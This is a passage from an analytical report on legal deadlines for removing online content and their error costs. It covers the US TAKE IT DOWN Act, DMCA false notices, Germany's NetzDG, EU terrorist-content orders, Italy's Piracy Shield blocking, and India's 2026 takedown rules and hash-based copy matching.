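The first cases came under the act's criminal provisions, which took effect a year earlier. In April 2026 James Strahler pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE). Federal agencies also seized two web domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for distributing fake sexual images. NCOSE, which campaigned for the act, presents these cases as proof that the government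 is enforcing it. They do show that the government is enforcing the criminal provisions, but neither case tested how a platform should handle a disputed request. The 12 warning letters didn't test this either, because a company with no request process breaks the act however "valid" is defined.

Such a test may arise easily. *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, from another law firm, Reed Smith, argues that a single complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows that someone submitted a valid request and the image is still online. The platform could respond that the request was invalid or that it had complied "reasonably", which is all the act requires. It could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over their users' posts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't expressly settle how the two laws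 interact. Constitutional challenges are also possible. The highest courts of six states have upheld criminal laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but the federal act differs from those laws mainly in its removal procedure.

### The case for believing the sender, and the case against

The Senate passed the act unanimously and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The National Organization for Women praised it, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children welcomed its coverage of real and altered images of children that may fall outside older laws on sexual abuse material. The low standard of proof is also practical, because a victim can rarely document that she did not consent. If the platform demands that evidence, the image stays up while more people save it.

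In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that requiring clear and simple reporting matches what civil society groups already recommend. But she objects to the fine, arguing that a lawyer asked whether one post is worth risking $53,000 will always say to take it down. She also doubts that the FTC, which has no experience regulating content moderation, can enforce the act fairly.

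The threshold calculations above support Branum's view of the direction of the pressure, but its strength depends on how often the FTC penalises a careful refusal, which the agency's early letters don't indicate. Other critics complain that the act may protect too few people. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's law blog, warns that one interpretation would exclude adult performers and sex workers, whose images others often republish without permission.

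The amount of over-removal the act causes will depend partly on how many senders lie. The 48-hour duty is too new for there to be much evidence on that, but American copyright law has used a similar procedure since 1998.

### How false copyright notices work

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a service keeps its safe harbour if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a proper notice. The Act sets no limit in hours, but a service that refuses a valid notice risks an expensive lawsuit, while one that removes lawful material usually risks nothing. People can exploit that difference to get lawful material removed.

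In spring 2026 the British trade publication Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that bought news sites and filled them with gambling links. Within days Google removed the article from its search results because of a copyright notice, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). The sender, who used the name "US Hub", claimed that Press Gazette had copied the article word for word from an unrelated story on The Verge, a technology news site. Google also removed a follow-up article by Search Engine Land after a second notice. Nobody has established who sent the notices. The removal was brief, but it happened at a company that Techdirt considers much more willing than most sites to reject such notices.

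Van der Sar, in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, reports on a Florida lawsuit in which The Dog Book, which sells photo books of dog breeds, accuses a rival of paying a contractor to get its social media accounts banned through false copyright notices. In early October Meta received six notices against The Dog Book's Instagram posts and acted on them, although all six named "The dog book" itself as the copyright owner. The contractor then contacted the bookseller, said a client was paying him $1,000, and offered to withdraw the notices if it took its pages offline for 30 hours so that he could collect the money. The complaint also says that people reported the bookseller's Facebook accounts more than 400 times for sexual content, although the pages show only dogs and books. No court has tested these allegations, and the defendants have not yet appeared.

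Simple checks at intake might have caught both sets of notices. Software can check in seconds whether one article is a copy of another. It can also detect when a supposed copyright owner is complaining about its own posts, which the owner could have deleted. The 400 reports are a reason not to treat the number of complaints as evidence. If the contractor's account is true, taking a page offline for 30 hours is worth $1,000 to somebody, so restoring it after two days would not remove the motive.

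The law does little to deter the senders. Under Section 512(f) of the DMCA, anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright is liable for damages. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, sued under that section after the city's public access television station sent YouTube three notices against 15 of the group's videos in September 2023. The videos were excerpts from the station's recordings of government meetings. YouTube removed the videos and temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election, according to a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the journalists (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*).

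The station won on 18 August 2026. The judge held that it had honestly considered fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, for instance for news reporting. According to *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a member of the station's staff had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on it, and targeted only clips with no editing or commentary beyond a title. A sender is liable only if it did not actually believe its notice was justified, so a poor analysis of fair use does not make it liable. The judge also held that a wish to censor the channel, even if proved, would not matter once the station had considered fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation plans to appeal.

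The station was a more sympathetic defendant than whoever attacked Press Gazette, because it at least owned the recordings and looked into the law. Some claims do get further, as in September 2026, when an Oregon court let an artist's claim against a rival proceed over notices sent to the online marketplaces Etsy and Shopify. But a Texas court confirmed the same month that the section provides only for damages, not an injunction, so even a strong claim under it will not get a post restored quickly.

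A false request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act could be harder to detect than either of the copyright schemes, because a platform has no original to compare with the image. The act's removal section also lacks even a weak equivalent of Section 512(f). But a false request can only target someone who has posted an intimate image, which rules out most news articles and ordinary photos. The people most exposed are probably adult performers, artists, and journalists who publish newsworthy nudity.

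### What Germany's NetzDG showed

Germany's NetzDG had already imposed a much broader duty, letting anyone complain about posts that violated any of about twenty criminal provisions, including those on incitement and insult. Platforms had 24 hours to act on manifestly unlawful posts and seven days for others. They could take longer than seven days if the decision depended on facts and they wanted to hear from the poster first, or if they referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body. Consent is also a question of fact, but the American act allows no extra time to settle it.

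According to their own reports for the first half of 2018, platforms deleted a smaller share of the content users reported than many critics had expected. Those critics had thought platforms would delete almost all of it.

| Platform | Items reported | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

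The enormous difference in volume came largely from how users had to file complaints. YouTube and Twitter built the NetzDG complaint into their normal reporting menus, while Facebook put it on a separate, hard-to-find form. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for understating the number of complaints in its report.

A platform that removes a small share of reported posts may still be removing mostly legal ones. If a tenth of the items reported to YouTube were illegal, at least 63% of the items it removed broke no German law. Heidi Tworek and Paddy Leerssen concluded in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (2019) that the platforms' transparency reports were not enough to determine whether over-removal had occurred.

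House rules make the figures even harder to interpret. Platforms checked each complaint against their own worldwide rules first and considered German law only if the post passed. Marc Liesching and colleagues, in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (2021), found that platforms made the great majority of their removals under house rules. Removing a lawful post under these rules isn't necessarily a mistake, and the platform might have removed it without any statute. But the threat of fines may also have led platforms to write stricter rules or apply them more readily, and the reports don't distinguish removals caused by that threat from those that would have happened anyway.

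Later studies disagree. The German government's 2020 evaluation found no clear evidence of over-removal, while Liesching and colleagues saw signs of it. For a study published in 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that Jacob Mchangama directs, collected comments from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels, checked later which had disappeared, and asked lawyers to assess them. In Germany, 99.7% of the missing Facebook comments and 98.9% of the missing YouTube comments were lawful. The study is good evidence that lawful comments disappear in large numbers, but it provides little evidence that the NetzDG was the reason, because page owners and commenters also delete comments, and most of the missing ones may never have been the subject of a NetzDG complaint.

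Germany repealed nearly all of the NetzDG in May 2024, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets no deadline in hours, took its place.

### Reject, ask, hide or remove

A platform can reject a request immediately if a required element is missing or the image is plainly not intimate. This takes little time and keeps obviously abusive requests from reaching reviewers. But people in distress often fill in forms badly, so the platform should tell them what is missing and let them add it without starting again.

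Asking for more information makes sense only when something about a request looks wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 complete requests are false. If the platform asks every sender for further proof, 80% of the false requesters and 10% of the genuine ones might drop out. That would stop 40 false requests but leave the images of 95 victims online. If it instead asks only the senders of 100 requests with a warning sign, 40 of which are false, the same dropout rates would stop 32 false requests and lose six genuine ones. These numbers are invented, but genuine requests probably outnumber false ones for this kind of image, so even a small burden on every sender would probably do more harm than good.

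Hiding the image while someone checks the request suits disputes over consent. The victim gets relief within minutes, and the platform can use the rest of the 48 hours to contact the poster, then delete or restore the image. The platform should not leave the image hidden indefinitely and assume that it has complied. The act requires platforms to "remove" an image, while the clause that protects them covers both removal and "disabling of access", so a court might treat the two as different. Hiding every image automatically would also let someone hired to file complaints take an image offline for hours, which is what the client is paying for. When the target is a news organisation or an account already targeted by false requests, a person should review the request before the platform hides anything.

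Immediate removal is the best response when the request is complete, the image shows a recognisable private person in an intimate setting, and nothing suggests that the sender is lying. Waiting would let more people see the image and would rarely produce better evidence. Immediate removal is also the only one of the four responses that clearly satisfies the act. The platform should still record the request and its reasons for removal so that it can reconsider if the poster objects later, since the poster has no statutory procedure to rely on.

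## Carrying out official orders within an hour or less: the European Union and Italy

Unlike a private removal request, an official order means that an authority has already decided the material is illegal. The firm still has to decide whether the order is authentic, clear enough to carry out, and within the authority's power to issue. The European Union's rules on terrorist content allow an hour for this, or longer if the order is defective. Italy's rules on pirate streams allow 30 minutes, and the firm cannot object before complying.

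### Checking an order under the EU regulation

Software can handle much of the authentication of an order. Under the European Union's terrorist content regulation, each member state names the authorities that may issue removal orders, and the European Commission lists them in an online register. The authority must fill in a standard form in a language the platform has said it accepts. It must send the form to the platform's contact point through a channel that lets the platform verify the sender and the time of receipt. Europol runs one such channel, PERCI.

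An authority that has never sent an order to a particular platform must explain the procedure and deadlines to it at least 12 hours before sending its first order. A small firm can use that time to find out what the regulation requires and put somebody on duty. The authority may skip the notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life.

The regulation covers services that store users' material and make it available to the public. It doesn't cover email or private messages. A platform could therefore dispute an order against a private message, but the regulation doesn't list lack of power to issue the order as a reason for delay. The platform would have to argue that the order contains a "manifest error", which the regulation doesn't define.

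To pause the one-hour deadline because an order is defective, the platform has to send the authority another standard form without undue delay, tick the reason, and specify the error or the information it needs. A dead link would probably count as a defect, as would a link to a channel with thousands of posts that doesn't identify which one to remove.

Doubt about whether the post is terrorist content doesn't qualify. An expert from a large platform told FRA that the firm often wants to ask about an authority's reasoning, especially when a post doesn't look like terrorist content, but usually has to remove the post first. Because the rule is for orders a platform cannot carry out, it doesn't help with clear orders that are wrong.

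| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Authority explains the procedure before its first order to a platform | At least 12 hours, except in emergencies |
| Platform removes the post or blocks it throughout the EU | One hour from receipt |
| Platform or user asks for a review of an order from another member state | 48 hours from receiving the order, or the information about it |
| Authority in the platform's home country decides on that request | 72 hours |
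| Platform preserves the removed material | Six months, or longer if a pending review requires it |
| Authority may forbid the platform to tell the user | Six weeks, renewable for another six |

The review in the fourth row is the main protection against a wrong order from abroad. The issuing authority must send a copy of the order to its counterpart in the country where the platform has its EU base, which can also review the order unprompted within 72 hours of receiving the copy. If the counterpart finds that the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights, the order lapses and the platform must restore the post immediately. A user who takes the full 48 hours to request a review may wait five days in total for an answer, even though the post was removed within an hour.

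A platform can restore a removed post only if it still has it, so it must keep the post, and any related data that would otherwise be lost with it, in secure storage. It may use them only for appeals and for preventing or investigating terrorist offences. A removal tool that deletes posts without preserving them would break the regulation even if it always met the deadline.

A platform's intake system can also hinder authorities sending orders. Meta asked authorities to submit orders through a web form. Spain's authority complained that the form left no way to send the advance notice or to copy the order to the authority in Meta's home country at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024).

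### How many orders authorities send

The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023. Spain sent the first two on 24 April that year, one against a document on Telegram that glorified right-wing attacks and the other against an Islamic State video on the Internet Archive. Both sites complied within the hour. From then until the end of December, the six countries that issued orders sent about 1.4 a day in total. Indian authorities, by comparison, referred nearly 2,000 web addresses a day in mid-2026.

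The orders came in bursts. Germany sent 249 of the 349 in the twelve weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, most of them to Telegram, including 16 on a single day. If all 16 had arrived together at one platform, and each had taken ten minutes, three people could have dealt with them within the hour, but a firm with one moderator could not. Across all 349 orders, one platform missed the deadline ten times and no other platform missed it.

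By the end of 2024, TikTok had received 191 orders, X 43, Facebook 33 and Instagram 23, according to FRA. Those 290 orders don't include any sent to Telegram, so the total for the EU must be considerably higher. Even so, a large platform can easily have a person read every order, but the penalties give it little reason to refuse one.

The European Commission concluded that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. Its evidence was mainly that authorities were issuing orders and platforms were obeying them, which doesn't show how much terrorist content remained online. The regulation required a fuller evaluation, covering fundamental rights, by June 2024, but FRA gives 2026 as the scheduled date.

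Authorities send far more referrals than orders, and platforms are free to ignore referrals. PERCI handled at least 14,615 referrals in the second half of 2023, about 42 times the number of orders issued up to then. Most of the officials FRA interviewed prefer referrals because referrals need less paperwork and usually get a post removed within a day. Several added that platforms respond more readily now that an order and a penalty may follow. A platform that removes everything in a referral to avoid an order no longer makes the decision the law leaves to it. The user whose post is removed also loses the review by a second authority, which applies only to orders.

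### From orders to prevention

An order identifies one post, so software does little beyond authenticating the order and finding the post. Automation matters much more once a regulator has found that a platform is "exposed" to terrorist content and the platform must look for such content itself. The platform must report its measures to the regulator within three months and every year after, and the regulator can demand more if the measures are inadequate.

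The regulation doesn't require the platform to automate this search or to monitor everything its users post, but a platform with millions of uploads a day can hardly search them by hand. Experts from all the professions FRA interviewed expected the duty to create strong pressure to automate. Because so few ordinary uploads are unlawful, an automated search will also remove many lawful posts.

According to FRA, Germany's regulator designated the music platform SoundCloud as exposed to terrorist content in 2023, after only two orders. The European Commission, however, reported that no platform had this status by the end of that year. TikTok received 191 orders and was given the same basic duties as SoundCloud. Some officials told FRA that two orders are a low threshold for a large platform, where some terrorist content will almost inevitably appear.

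### What practitioners told the Fundamental Rights Agency

FRA interviewed 62 people between July 2024 and January 2025, for about 90 minutes each. They worked for the authorities that apply the regulation, for platforms, or for universities and civil society groups. FRA promised them anonymity and supplemented the interviews with research on the law in all 27 member states. Platform staff were the smallest group because some of the most relevant platforms refused to take part. FRA does not claim that its findings are representative. Hardly anyone had yet worked with the duties of an exposed platform, so the interviewees' comments on them are mostly predictions.

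They had more experience with orders. One platform always removes the post first and reviews it afterwards. Another said it would remove a post within minutes. Larger platforms try to assess the post before removing it but find an hour too short. The authorities are more relaxed than the regulation suggests, and some officials consider a response within 24 hours acceptable. If a day is often soon enough, the one-hour limit could probably be longer for material that isn't spreading quickly.

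The review by a second authority appears weak in practice. One official responsible for it admitted to sometimes not opening the file because they trusted other European states. Nobody FRA interviewed knew of an order that such a review had overturned, and FRA found no court challenge to an order by the end of 2024. Officials said this was because they target only clear-cut content. Other interviewees said that users often don't learn why a post was removed, or see no point in recovering it weeks later. FRA's interviews can't settle the disagreement because the agency didn't examine a sample of the orders.

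The interviews also suggest that platforms give the most careful human attention to posts that authorities have already assessed. Posts flagged by officials go to specialist staff inside the company, while those flagged by software go to frontline moderators, who are increasingly contractors. These moderators may have 10 to 20 seconds for each post and a quota on how many they can pass to a specialist. Platform staff said that a person generally assesses software-flagged posts before removal, but interviewees with moderation experience said that matching software blocks known copies automatically. They also said that during high-risk events such as protests, a platform may remove everything its software flags and review it up to 24 hours later.

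In an example FRA cites from May 2021, before the regulation applied, Meta mistakenly put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because it resembled the name of an armed group on official terrorist lists. Searches for the hashtag then stopped showing posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. The mistake hid every post that used the hashtag, whereas a removal order would have affected only one post because it names a single web address.

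### How Piracy Shield works

Italy's Piracy Shield relies entirely on block lists. The regulator, AGCOM, runs the platform, and internet access providers must act on its notices. These providers don't host the pirate stream, so all they can do is stop their customers from reaching an address.

The address may be a domain name or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. One machine can serve thousands of unrelated websites, and blocking its IP address cuts off all of them.

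A rights holder, such as a football league or a broadcaster, submits a ticket with the addresses and evidence of the illegal stream. The platform stores the evidence, but nobody at AGCOM assesses it before the block. The providers' systems query the platform, collect the new addresses and block them. The rights holder alone is responsible for the accuracy of the ticket, according to *90th Minute*, a study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

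In February 2024, soon after the launch, a ticket listed an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers other firms' websites from shared servers. The block made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. At that time, the platform had no procedure for requesting that an address be unblocked.

Parliament changed the law in October 2024. Owners of blocked addresses can now ask AGCOM to lift a block if they demonstrate that no illegal activity is taking place. Lifting it may take up to five days. But the amendment also extended the power to block from addresses that serve piracy exclusively to those that do so "predominantly", a word the law doesn't define.

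On the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder reported a Google domain that delivers files for Google Drive and YouTube. Providers blocked it, and both services failed in Italy for several hours. Some users had trouble throughout the next day because DNS servers, which translate domain names into IP addresses, had stored the blocked answer. The procedure didn't require anybody to look at the domain, which almost any network engineer would have recognised as Google's.

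### Counting the sites blocked by mistake

AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses, so Sommese and colleagues started from a copy leaked online. They checked it against two websites, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian provider, where anyone can look up a single address. By 4 June 2025 they had confirmed 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names that Piracy Shield had blocked since February 2024. Providers were still blocking 98.6% of the IP addresses. AGCOM had released more than half of the domain names, probably to stay within the platform's original limit of 18,000 names rather than because it had found mistakes.

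The researchers then searched large databases of internet names for other sites that depended on the blocked addresses. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 still responded, and inspected those by hand. They identified 617 as streaming sites and 510 as unrelated to streaming, and could not classify the other 804. The 510 included the websites of a car mechanic, a convent and an accountant in Italy, and 19 Albanian sites that shared one IP address. Blocks on IP addresses affected 508 of the 510. The researchers also found 665 unrelated sites that blocks had affected in the past.

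Only 131 IP addresses, about 1.2% of those still blocked, caused the 508 cases. That share is a minimum, because the databases don't cover the whole internet and the researchers counted only sites that still responded. They also assumed that every domain name a rights holder had reported was a pirate site, so their count leaves out mistakes like the Google Drive report, and the study doesn't measure how often the tickets are wrong.

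Many blocks were probably correct at first and became wrong later. Hosting companies reassign an IP address when a customer leaves, but the blocks last almost indefinitely, according to APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary of the research. The next customer therefore inherits the block. A Portuguese hosting firm that rented such an address noticed only that its email no longer reached Italian customers, and asked for a replacement without knowing that Piracy Shield was the cause. On average, the affected sites had been blocked for about 320 days.

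### The case for Piracy Shield, and the dispute with Cloudflare

The best argument for the 30-minute limit is that a football match lasts about two hours, so a block the next morning comes too late to protect the live broadcast. Spain's league, LaLiga, estimates that piracy costs it about €200 million a year. The argument is weaker for films and television series, to which AGCOM extended the platform in March 2025, because most of them keep their value longer than a match does.

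AGCOM first responded to reports of wrongful blocking by accusing journalists of inventing them, according to TorrentFreak (2024), a news site that is highly critical of the system. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts* acknowledges that the authorities and many rights holders consider the blocking a success, but reports that losses have kept rising. An internet traffic analysis described in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* offers the regulator some support. Both findings could be true, because losses might have risen faster without the blocks.

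Pirates can easily get around the blocks. Sommese and colleagues had historical records for 6,630 of the blocked domain names, and 4,039 of those later pointed to at least one new IP address that wasn't on the blocklist. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi called for the platform's suspension after the major errors.

The dispute with Cloudflare is about who has to apply the list. The October 2024 amendment extended the duty to DNS services, wherever they operate. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest, refused to apply the blocks on its service. It objected that no judge reviews the reports and that filtering could affect users outside Italy. In January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of about €14 million, and Cloudflare said it would fight the fine.

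### Few orders or many reports

The EU's system is slower and narrower than Italy's. In the EU, an official examines each post before issuing an order, the platform can see what it is removing, and a mistake normally removes a single post. An Italian provider sees only an address, and one mistake can take down thousands of sites.

Volume doesn't fully explain why Italy has no check. Rights holders submitted an average of 7.75 tickets a day, each naming about 14 addresses. They sent 38% of the tickets on Sundays, or about 20 tickets and 290 addresses on a typical Sunday. At five minutes per address, reviewing them would take about 24 hours, so three people could do it over eight hours of football. Matches that kick off together would require more people, perhaps six or eight. AGCOM could review the addresses once on behalf of all providers.

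A court order does not remove the need to check each address. OONI, which measures internet censorship, reports in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* that Spanish providers have regularly blocked IP addresses during LaLiga matches under such an order since February 2025. *Spain’s LALIGA piracy blocks knocked out 500,000+ innocent websites* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OONI's finding that the blocks had affected more than 500,000 legitimate sites, including those of Amnesty International and Greenpeace. The method differs from that of the Italian study, so the totals aren't comparable. Although the Spanish blocks are tied to match days, they still affected legitimate sites because many of the addresses belong to shared machines.

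France's regulator verified each report before providers blocked anything, and the blocks expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues note that the French system drew few complaints of collateral damage, which they attribute to the time limit. Spain's experience suggests the verification mattered at least as much. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking.

Letting providers pause the deadline for a manifest error, as the EU regulation allows platforms to do, would have helped with the Google Drive report but not the convent, because an Italian network engineer would not have recognized its IP address. Software could look up in seconds how many known sites share an address and send heavily shared ones to a person for review before blocking them. That would catch addresses that are shared on the day of the report. Blocks also have to expire, because an address may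 pass to a new customer months later.

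## Carrying out orders and removing copies automatically: India in 2026

Under India's rules, once a police officer or a ministry names a post in an order, a large platform must restrict it within three hours and also block anything "exactly identical" that other people have posted. A mistaken order can therefore affect everyone who shared the same picture, much as an Italian block on a shared IP address affects other sites at that address.

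### The rules before and after February 2026

For more than a decade, the government's blocking orders rested on Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. According to Sinha, the Supreme Court upheld that section in 2015 because it allowed blocking only on narrow grounds, such as sovereignty and public order. The section also required reasoned written orders and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard.

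The police use a different provision, Section 79(3)(b), which takes away a platform's safe harbour if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. In 2023 the government authorised federal and state agencies, including the police, to send these notices about anything that any Indian law prohibits. A platform can refuse a notice if it is prepared to defend the post in court, a choice the EU's terrorist content regulation does not give. X refuses police notices when it considers a post lawful, according to The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content*, which summarises reporting by the newspaper The Hindu.

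The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) then shortened the deadlines. Its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* made the changes below.

| Duty | Until 19 February 2026 | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a post named in a court order or official notice | 36 hours | Three hours |
| Act on a complaint about intimate images | 24 hours | Two hours |
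| Resolve users' other complaints, in general | 15 days | Seven days |
| Search for copies of restricted posts (large platforms) | "Endeavour to deploy" tools | "Deploy" tools |

The amendment also requires police notices to come from an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. Earlier changes, which took effect in November 2025, were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", according to Digital India, a government website.

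Platforms must also ensure "appropriate human oversight" of the tools and review them periodically for accuracy and bias, according to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, Reuters, 2026). These safeguards predate the amendment. They are part of the existing rule on proactive searches by large platforms, and the ministry did not repeat them in its new rule on AI-generated material, according to Mondaq's *India IT Intermediary Rules Amended*. The wording is broad enough that a platform could call its oversight "appropriate" whether it has a person approve every match or tests a small sample twice a year.

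The three-hour limit applies to the post named in the order, and the rule on copies sets no number of hours. The risk of losing the safe harbour is a stronger reason than the deadline for a platform to block copies without checking them, because a platform that leaves up a copy of material an authority has already ordered removed can hardly claim it didn't know the material was unlawful.

### The Sahyog portal and its volumes

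Officials send most takedown notices through Sahyog, a portal that the home ministry launched in 2024. An authorised officer fills in an online form, and the portal passes the notice to the platform. The Wire reports that officers can send notices in bulk and that the notices get no independent review.

On 1 April 2026, the cybercrime department of the Goa police filed a one-page complaint against an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. The police accused the account of defaming prominent people, including the state's chief minister, but cited no posts. Instagram blocked the whole account in India. Under the EU regulation, a platform could have paused the deadline and asked for the address of a post.

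Published counts of the notices differ, mostly because they measure different things.

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 298,000 | March to July 2026 | Web addresses that all authorities sent to all platforms |
| About 244,000 | March to July 2026 | The part of that total that came from state authorities |
| "Nearly 200,000" | March to July 2026 | Removal orders, according to a press freedom group |
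| 65,091 | January to June 2026 | Items that agencies and courts asked Google to remove |
| 5.44 million | January to June 2026 | Items Meta restricted in India, including copies |

The 244,000 in Mishra's headline is the states' share, 82% of the 298,000 total, so the two figures don't conflict. The estimate of 54 reviewers a day for the national queue is unchanged, and the lower estimate of 44 covers only the notices from states.

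The third figure is harder to explain. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, takes it from Reporters Without Borders (RSF). One order can list several addresses, which might account for the gap, but the number could also come from an earlier or partial count. Iyer compares it with 2,300 orders in the year from October 2024, an almost ninetyfold increase, but this probably exaggerates the growth. In its annual report, cited by The Wire, the home ministry counted 111,185 items blocked under Section 79(3)(b) by the end of March 2025, so the 2,300 must measure something much narrower.

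*Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that, according to the government's press office, most takedowns over the past two years targeted material linked to serious crime, such as financial fraud and child sexual abuse. Mishra reports that the federal Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C) concentrates on scams and on offences against women and children. But states sent four fifths of the addresses, and I4C's priorities are weak evidence of what state police ask for. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the government's claim. A request for information about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered, and only one police station replied to journalists' questions to the Delhi police.

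### Does anyone at Meta read the order?

Meta reportedly connected its systems directly to Sahyog so that they carry out removal requests without review by its employees. Iyer attributes this to RSF and presents it as Meta's way of meeting the three-hour limit. In April, The Hindu had reported that Meta restricts access to a post as soon as a notice arrives. RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* notes that The Hindu's article cited a source at the company. These reports may therefore rest on very few people with direct knowledge.

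In August, the government's fact-checking unit called reports about automated blocking misleading. It said that the technical link dated from 2025, that Meta had asked for it, and that only authorised officers can start a removal.

So both sides agree that the link exists. If the government has the date right, Meta requested it when it still had 36 hours to comply, so the three-hour limit can't have been the original reason for it. But the reply doesn't show whether anyone at Meta reads the orders. This kind of link, called an API, lets two computer systems exchange data, and it can either put an order into a reviewer's queue or trigger a block.

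Meta's own pages also leave it unclear whether employees read each original order. *How we assess reports of content violating local law* says the company reviews government requests in line with its human rights policy. *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* says that in "limited countries" the law obliges Meta to restrict content automatically and at scale, and Vengattil and Kalra confirm that India is one of them. But the automatic restriction may apply only to copies, and employees may still read the original orders. The allegation that they don't still rests on unnamed sources.

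The Hindu also reported, perhaps more importantly, that Meta does not restore a post even after it accepts that the removal was unlawful, and instead asks the government for an unblocking order. If so, Meta's staff could review a removal after the three hours have passed, find a mistake and still leave the post down. Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, told the newspaper that Meta is removing content the law doesn't require it to remove. He added that in 2012, long before Sahyog, a study by the centre found platforms in India removing whatever people complained about.

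### How software recognises a copy

Many copies of a picture change slightly as people share them, for instance when a messaging app compresses them, so a platform needs a perceptual hash such as Meta's PDQ to catch them. To compute it, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which discards the colour and most of the fine detail. It then uses a calculation called the discrete cosine transform to describe the grid as a sum of light and dark waves, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest waves. For each wave it writes a 1 if the strength is above the median and a 0 if it is not. These 256 bits form a fingerprint of the picture's broad layout.

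Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and the usual limit of 31 differing bits would be 12 standard deviations below the average. False matches are therefore unlikely to come from pure coincidence. Most come from pictures that share something, such as posters made from the same template or two versions of one photograph.

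Suppose the police order a platform to restrict an image in which somebody has added a false quotation to a photograph of a politician. The distances in this table are invented to illustrate how this kind of hash behaves.

| New post | Bits that differ | Limit of 0 bits | Limit of 31 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same image, unchanged | 0 | Match | Match |
| The same image, compressed by a messaging app | 6 | Missed | Match |
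| The image with a fact-checker's small "false" stamp | 14 | No match | False match |
| The original photograph without the quotation | 24 | No match | False match |
| The same image, heavily cropped | 70 | Missed | Missed |
| Another photograph of the same politician | 120 | No match | No match |

If the platform raises the limit to catch the compressed copy, it also catches the original photograph, which the politician's own party may have posted months earlier. A system that searches old posts whenever a new order arrives would then restrict that photograph. But the software would not restrict every picture of the politician, because it compares the layout of images and does not recognise faces.

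For video, software usually takes fingerprints of many frames, and the platform has to decide how much of two videos must match. If a few seconds are enough, an order against a misleading clip of a court hearing could also lead the platform to remove a news report that uses the same footage. This might explain what happened to LiveLaw's reels on Supreme Court proceedings, but there is no evidence for it yet.

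Even a limit of zero would not solve the problem of context. A fact-checker may upload the false quotation unchanged with a caption explaining that it is fake, which gives the post the opposite meaning. Defamation and incitement depend on what the speaker is asserting, so an order against one post does not establish that another post with the same picture breaks the law. Matching is much safer for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whatever the caption.

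The Indian rule applies to information that is "exactly identical in content" to something the platform has already restricted. If "information" includes the caption, a platform that compares only pictures blocks more than the rule requires. If it means the picture alone, the rule itself requires platforms to block the fact-checker's post. Meta describes its matches as "100% identical copies", which fits either reading.

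### How one wrong order multiplies

If a platform restricts a post under a mistaken order and stores the picture's fingerprint, and 500 other people have posted the same picture, it wrongly removes their 500 posts too. A test of the matching software would find no errors, because it checks whether two pictures are the same, and the mistake was in the order.

The error rate among removals can therefore be far higher than the error rate among orders. Let *e* be the share of orders that are wrong, *w* the average number of copies of a wrongly condemned post and *c* the average number for a correctly condemned one. The share of copies that the platform removes wrongly is

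*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*).

If 2% of removal orders are wrong and every post has 15 copies, 2% of the removed copies are lawful. If the wrongly removed posts have 500 copies each and the others still have 15, the share rises to about 40%. Jokes about politicians and footage of protests can easily have hundreds of copies. But scammers also post the same advertisement thousands of times, and if correct orders mostly target such advertisements, the share of wrongful removals could be below 2%.

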